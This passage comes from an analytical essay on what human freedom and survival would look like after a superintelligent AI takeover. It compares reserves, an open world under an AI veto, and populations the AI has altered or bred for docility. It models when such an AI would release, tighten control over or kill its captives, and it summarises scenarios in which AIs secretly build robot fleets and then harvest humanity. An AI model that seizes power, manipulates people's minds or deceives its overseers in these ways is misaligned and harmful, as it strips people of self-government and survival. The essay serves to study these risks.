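Children whom the AI had bred for docility are the hardest case. Nobody ever altered them, and like everyone, they act from a temperament they were born with. But the AI chose their parents to give them a temperament that suited it. Whether their choices are their own depends on whether one considers only the children or also the AI's plan in breeding them.

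People can also lose wishes without drugs or breeding. The social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that shrink to fit what is available, as when the fox in the fable cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The person does not notice the change, unlike a monk who deliberately tries to give up a desire. Residents of a reserve would probably develop such preferences. For example, a girl who is good at mathematics but can never see a computer may come to believe that computing is dull.

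If freedom meant getting what one wants, this would make her freer. *Freedom*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sets out Pettit's argument against that conclusion. On that definition, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want only what the warden allows, even while the door stayed locked. Harris takes the point further by imagining a God Machine that decides that beauty and sex lead people astray, and so engineers all future children to be blind, incapable of sexual pleasure and unaware of what they are missing.

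Dismissing everything that contented people report would be a mistake. Someone who moves to a village may come to love it because she has got to know it, and if a critic called all such feelings adaptation, she would have no way to show that she was happy. One check would be to offer people the missing option, with good information about it, and see what they want. The girl in the reserve might be fascinated by a computer within a week. But someone whom the AI had altered thoroughly would still refuse the option, so the check would make his contentment look genuine.

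### What a people could decide together

Adding up individual freedoms does not show whether a people governs itself. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for a single agent's empowerment cannot be extended directly to several interacting agents. In a referendum of ten thousand residents, one vote almost never changes the result, although the voters together decide it. Conversely, everybody in the open world might have a million possible lives, while all of them together could not change one rule about computers.

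Collective agency depends on whether a people can change its rules, renegotiate its position and leave. The God Machine debate includes a small model of partial self-government. Harris asked who would review the machine, and Persson and Savulescu suggested a democratically elected assembly. The assembly could move borderline acts from the permitted list to the forbidden one as circumstances changed. But killing and torturing innocent people would be permanently forbidden, certain other acts would be permanently permitted, and the machine would interfere if the assembly was about to decide otherwise. Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy, but say that democracy is not infallible.

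A superintelligence could offer people the same kind of assembly but not let it repeal the ban on rivals. Some democracies also put a few principles beyond amendment, as Germany does with human dignity. But Germans wrote that rule, and they could still organise to replace the whole constitution. Under the AI, people would not have chosen the ban. They also couldn't know how many other rules were beyond change if the AI quietly changed the minds of members who came close to challenging one.

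In the reserve, a council could decide on schools, taxes, marriage and worship, which is more than many human populations have been able to do. But it could not change the border or the limit on technology, and perhaps could not control the number of births. To renegotiate these terms, it would need something to offer or a credible threat. Containment prevents the residents from threatening the AI, and the AI probably wants nothing that they can make. They could still ask for changes, and the AI might agree, but they would have no leverage if it refused.

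In the open world, people could keep their states, parties and parliaments, and decide almost everything that governments decide now. But a movement for independence begins as talk, so the AI would have to judge when the talk had become dangerous. If it waited until people had acquired chips and a warehouse, they could campaign openly for an end to its rule but never bring it about. If it stepped in while they were still only talking, its veto would cover politics as well as engineering. People could move between countries, but every country would be within the AI's reach.

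The altered population might have the widest formal powers of the three. The AI could let its members vote every year on whether to end its rule, and promise to obey the result, because it would know in advance how they would vote. They would still have little real self-government, because they would be unable to want independence.

### A good life or a zoo

Writers who agree that a takeover would leave people without power disagree about what life would then be like. Vladimir Nesov, one of the more hopeful, argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that people who survived on a small share of the universe's resources could live well within it and make their own decisions.

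Nesov argues that a superintelligence would have no use for people, and so no motive to exploit them. Farm animals suffer because farmers extract something from them, and conquered peoples have often suffered for the same reason. Once the AI had allotted people a share of matter and energy, it would need only a fraction of that share to run their world well. Its control would not have to be coercive, because one of its aims could be to let people decide for themselves. Nesov compares this control to the laws of physics, which people obey exactly in every detail without having their will coerced.

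In the discussion below the essay, he explains that making humanity harmless would mean leaving people unable to do damage, perhaps because they had no direct access to the physical level of the world. It would not mean altering their minds so that they could no longer consider doing damage or work towards it. He does accept that limiting humanity's resources would be a harm. Humanity would have a tiny part of the about four billion galaxies within reach. No person could grow into the equal of the strongest AIs, and in the far future humanity's resources would run out sooner than a larger share would.

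Nesov's rough guesses are perhaps a 2 per cent chance that humanity gets a significant part of those resources, a 20 per cent chance of extinction, and a 1 per cent chance of a future badly at odds with what people would want. That leaves about a 77 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment. These odds depend on his premise that AIs would care about humanity at least slightly.

Soares has written that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best reduce humanity to something like zoo animals. Animals in a good zoo have food, company and a vet, but they cannot leave or bargain with their keepers, who decide how large the enclosure is, which animals may breed and whether the zoo stays open.

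Nesov's case therefore relies on the range of options and on authorship, while Soares's comparison with a zoo relies on non-domination and collective agency. To that extent, both could be right about the same world. The zoo comparison is weakest on options and authorship, because humans, unlike zoo animals, could still study astronomy or run schools. It fits the altered population best, because zoos also breed animals for generations in conditions that suit the keepers.

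Nesov's comparison with physics is weakest on domination, because a superintelligence can decide to treat people differently and gravity cannot. One reader of the essay thought the arrangement very fragile, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out, while one that valued them slightly more would share real power with them. Another compared the AI to a billionaire giving to charity and pointed out that people would not get to choose what they received, which might be storage space for a brain scan.

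Nesov thinks that if humanity survives, it will live under a superintelligence's government, whether or not people succeed in making one that shares their interests. He could therefore answer that Pettit's objection might apply to the best outcome as well as to a takeover. But people would have some say in how a superintelligence ruled if they had built it to respond to them, whereas after losing a war to it they would have none, and by Nesov's own description their position would be permanent.

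The verdicts below assume that the AI keeps each arrangement as described.

| Test | Self-governing reserve | Open world with an AI veto | Contented altered population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of options | Much narrower, above all in science, medicine and travel | Almost complete | Almost complete, unless people have lost skills or senses |
| Non-domination | Fails | Fails | Fails, and the AI has already used its power |
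| Authorship of choices | Largely survives, though wishes may shrink to fit the reserve | Survives for single acts while the AI stays idle, but control over a whole life does not | Fails for people the AI has altered; open to dispute for those it has bred |
| Collective agency | Real power over local rules, but none over the border or the technology limit | Wide power over ordinary politics, but none over the ban | Possibly full voting rights, but no wish to use them against the AI |

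## Whether containment would last

The AI could change any of these arrangements at any time. It might relax the town's rules, tighten them or kill all the residents, and they could not stop it.

### Why the rules would tend to tighten

Suppose the AI initially believes that residents seriously attempt to build a rival about once a century, as firmly as if it had watched the town for a hundred years and seen one attempt. After ten quiet years, its estimate falls slightly, to one attempt in 110 years. If somebody instead makes an attempt during those ten years, the estimate rises to two in 110 years, nearly double the original. The town would then need another ninety quiet years to bring the estimate back to where it started. Recovery may take even longer, because the AI cannot easily tell whether residents have become peaceful or whether the fence is stopping them.

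The AI could also impose new restrictions easily, because the residents would bear nearly all of the burden. If somebody ground window glass into lenses for a laser, the AI could replace every window in town with a steel shutter, which would use some steel but leave the residents without daylight. Canada's police stopped enforcing the pass system because of legal advice, but the town has no court that can overrule the AI.

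The AI would not keep tightening the rules forever. Each new rule reduces an already smaller danger, and eventually the remaining danger matters less to the AI than the steel needed to enforce another rule. Harsh rules can also create enemies. A man who has lived quietly for forty years might join a plot when the AI shutters his windows, and the plot would lead to more rules. An AI that understood people well would expect this and might relax a rule to keep them calm. But it would do so only for its own safety, and it might restore the rule if a drug calmed them more reliably.

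### What it would take for the AI to let people go

As the AI's lead over humans grows, free humans become less dangerous to it, but guarding them would probably take fewer resources too, so the growing lead does not by itself end containment.

The earlier model weighed s, the resources spent on guarding people, against the extra danger of freeing them, here called d, multiplied by the AI's caution, λ. If the AI also sees some value v in their being free, release is the better policy when

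v + s > λd.

Suppose d starts at one in a million and halves every ten years, guarding people initially takes a ten-billionth of the AI's resources, and λ is 1. The table shows when release becomes worthwhile.

| Resources needed for guarding | Value the AI sees in freedom | When it releases people |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | None | After about 133 years |
| Halve every 20 years | None | After about 266 years |
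| Halve every 10 years | None | Never |
| Halve every 10 years | One hundred-billionth | After about 166 years |

In the third row, people eventually become almost harmless, but the AI still has no reason to free them, because guarding them takes fewer resources than it would expect to lose by letting them go. A tiny but lasting preference for human freedom changes this result. The AI might value people making their own choices, want the extra output of free workers, or expect visitors who object to captivity.

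The danger that people pose to the AI also has to keep falling after their release. Free people would have children, rebuild their industry and perhaps travel to other stars, so the AI's lead would have to grow faster than their abilities. The AI could test this by freeing one village for a year, since it could recapture the villagers as long as they stayed within its reach. It would probably keep its ban on rivals and move people from the reserve into an open world where it held a veto. Full independence would require the AI to give up its power to intervene, and it would gain little from that.

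### When the reasons for keeping people run out

The AI may no longer need people by the time they are harmless enough to free. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of nearly everyone, as possibilities to avoid rather than predictions. In one scenario, two AIs announce that they have taken control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humanity sides with them, and together they win a global war.

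The survivors live pleasant, entertaining lives under the AIs' control, and many fall in love with AI systems meant to placate them. The ruling AIs secretly build a large fleet of robots until their economy can run without people. The survivors do not notice because they can no longer investigate security matters. The AIs then harvest every living thing, including humans, as building material and fuel for a new generation of carbon-based machines.

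The AIs in this scenario treat people well to avoid further conflict, so this good treatment is not evidence that they will keep people alive. Residents of the town could be in the same position without being able to find out.

A formal model suggests how suddenly such a change could come. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies competing families of AI systems. Systems in the same family share software and infrastructure, so one failure can disable many of them at once. People can then restart them, and may favour those that have helped people. Helping people slows a family's growth in normal times but improves its recovery after a failure.

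A family can also insure itself by investing in its own repairs. Let c be the share of its growth that a system gives up to help people, h the repair capacity people can offer it, and a the accuracy with which they direct repairs to helpful systems. Helping people is the better insurance as long as

(2a − 1)h / c > z,

where z is the repair capacity that the family gets for each unit it invests in itself. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a is 0.95, h is 1 and c is 0.1, so the left side is 9. While z is below 9, the fastest-growing family has about 45 per cent of its systems helping people. Once z passes 9, none of them do. People would see no gradual decline in helpfulness to warn them.

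In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that cannot repair themselves at all cannot drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population weakens them as well. A singleton has no competitors to force it to drop people as soon as they become inefficient, and it might keep them because it is fond of them. But if it kept them only to repair its machines, it would make much the same comparison as the families in the model do.

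Other reasons for keeping people can also run out. An AI that preserves them to impress aliens might stop after exploring everything within its reach and finding none. One that keeps people to study them might learn all it wants to know. Affection has no such natural end, but an AI that is fond of people might decide that records of them are enough.

### Replacing people with records

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people only as software might take a trillionth of the AI's resources, and keeping their bodies alive less than a billionth. If bodies actually took half a billionth, an AI willing to devote only a ten-billionth of its resources to human survival would scan everyone's brain and let the bodies die. Storing the scans without running them would take even less.

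In the discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov accepts that a sufficiently stingy AI could skip even the scans. It could restart humanity at a more convenient time from genetic data, internet archives and a temporary society of AIs pretending to be human. He says this would kill everyone now alive but preserve the future of humanity. In the same discussion, a reader considering whether to have their brain frozen said that a copy with similar memories would be more like a twin brother than a continuation of their life.

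An AI that kept people for information could test whether copies of them were good enough to replace them. It might run a copy beside the living original for a year and compare what they said and did. If it found no difference that mattered to it, it would no longer need the original. An AI that cared about the people themselves would have to decide for everyone whether a copy is the same person as the original.

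The pressure to replace people with records would be strongest in the first months or years, when sparing them would slow the AI's early expansion. Once that expansion is over, killing people would not recover the lost time and would gain the AI only the little land and energy they still use, so even a very weak reason to keep them alive might be enough.

### The arithmetic of long periods

Even a small yearly risk becomes a large one if it continues for long enough. If h is now the chance each year that the AI switches to killing people, the chance that they survive t years is

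(1 − h)^t.

| Yearly chance of a switch to killing | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | Almost certain | Almost certain | 99.9% |

At a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, people have about a 74 per cent chance of surviving 300 years and a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Greenblatt's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of extinction covers only the first 300 years after a takeover, so it does not settle whether containment would last.

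The yearly risk need not stay constant. Suppose people don't know which of two AIs rules them. One will never kill them, and the other has a 1 per cent chance each year of deciding to. If the two are equally likely, the risk in the first year is 0.5 per cent. If that risk stayed constant, people would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. Their actual chance is about 50 per cent, because the first AI never kills them and the second almost certainly does so within that time. If they are still alive after 500 years, they can be more than 99 per cent sure that they live under the first. But surviving that long would not reassure them about a third kind of AI, one that was waiting until its robots could replace them.

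The risk could also fall because the AI gradually settles on a policy. If the risk began at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, people would have about an 82 per cent chance of surviving forever.

A settled policy could bring the risk of containment ending close to zero. Human rulers die, lose power or listen to new advisers, but a singleton need not have a successor. It could keep three copies of its goals and compare them every year, so that two good copies could correct a damaged one. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance of damage each year, the chance of two being damaged in the same year would be about three in a trillion, or about 0.3 per cent over a billion years. Nesov likewise argues that if AIs can prevent their own values and those of their descendants from drifting, even a slight concern for people could persist indefinitely.

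The weak point is the assumption that the copies are independent, since three copies that reason the same way could all accept the same bad argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says that one of the weakest parts of his own essay series is the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, and he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

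Stable goals would not guarantee stable treatment. An AI that kept its captives alive because it wanted to trade with aliens might kill them if it concluded that no aliens existed, even though its goal had not changed. The risk stays near zero only if the AI values living people for their own sake, or has some other reason to keep them alive that new facts cannot remove. The same stability could also keep people contained for a billion years.

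### Mistakes by the keeper

A settled policy protects people from the AI changing its mind, but not from accidents. The AI might misunderstand what people need. For example, it could provide excellent food and medicine but arrange the town in a way that made people unwilling to raise children. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the last, a population of ten thousand would fall to about a hundred in sixteen generations, or some 400 years. That would give the AI plenty of time to notice and try something else, but it might not be paying attention if keeping people was a very minor goal.

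A failure of life support could kill the survivors much sooner. Suppose they live in ten sealed habitats, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal breakdown every year. If the breakdowns are independent and the AI replaces lost habitats, all ten will almost never fail in the same year. But if the habitats share a design, one hidden flaw could destroy them all. With a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of such a failure, humanity would probably last 1,000 years but would almost certainly not last a million. The limit on technology adds to the danger, because residents who are forbidden advanced tools cannot repair their air supply.

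A false alarm could kill people even if the keeper's machines worked as designed. In another scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, governments build fixed "red lines" into fleets of military drones. The rules start out narrow, but the counterattacks are excessive. One violation triggers a response that crosses a deeper red line, and the fighting escalates into a war that kills almost everyone.

Something similar could happen in a reserve. A faulty heater might look to the sensors like a hidden data centre, so the machines seal the gate. Residents who need to reach the hospital outside try to force the gate open, and the machines classify this as an uprising. If their orders are to destroy the town before a rival AI can escape, they could kill everyone there. The AI could insist on a second check before using lethal force, but a real rival would use that time to spread. The AI is therefore more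 likely to kill people by mistake the more quickly it thinks it has to act.

### Whether the AI could bind itself

An AI might try to make its policy permanent by promising to keep people alive. Outside enforcement would be difficult because a guardian strong enough to stop the AI from breaking the promise would be a rival, and the AI could override any weaker one. The AI might instead remove the need for an enforcer by rewriting its own goals so that it no longer wanted to break the promise.

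People would still not know whether it had done so. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers a young AI that humans could still shut down, and which offers them a share of the universe if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Even if the AI could commit itself, humans could not distinguish a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake about what it would later want. The companion compares them to people buying used cars from salesmen who can tell that they know nothing about cars and so have no reason to show them the good ones.

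After a takeover, people would have even less to rely on. The companion notes that European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. People usually keep their word partly because they expect to deal with each other again, but those powers believed they would not have to.

Superintelligences might be able to trust each other. The companion describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Its creators proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences could also supervise the building of a third that both trusted, and hand power to it gradually. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AIs could avoid common failures of diplomacy if they were much better able to commit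 than humans are. But these methods require partners who can inspect each other's minds, and the town's residents could not inspect the AI's.

Who benefits from an AI's promise depends on what the AI gets for making it. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, a ruling AI limits itself because it wants people to produce more. The limits work only if people believe they are real, and they stop being worthwhile to the AI when human output no longer matters. *Honorable AI* describes an offer that humans might make to an AI before they connect it to the outside world. The AI would promise to destroy every attempt to build advanced AI for 1,000 years, otherwise affect human life as little as possible, and then leave humans half of the universe. Both sides could gain from this because humans would still have something to offer, which they would not have after losing a war.

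The AI might still make a promise to impress somebody else, such as aliens or, as a reader of Nesov's essay suggests, future versions of itself. An alien superintelligence might be able to check the promise, which would give the AI a reason to make it genuine. People would then be safe for as long as the AI thought such a visitor might come.

The best case for people is an AI that already cares about them and worries that it might later stop. It could bind itself to protect what it values now, whether or not anyone was watching. But that would mean giving up its power to kill the captives if they became dangerous, and a cautious AI would probably want an exception for emergencies. The AI alone would decide what counted as an emergency, so its commitment would be weakest when people most needed protection.
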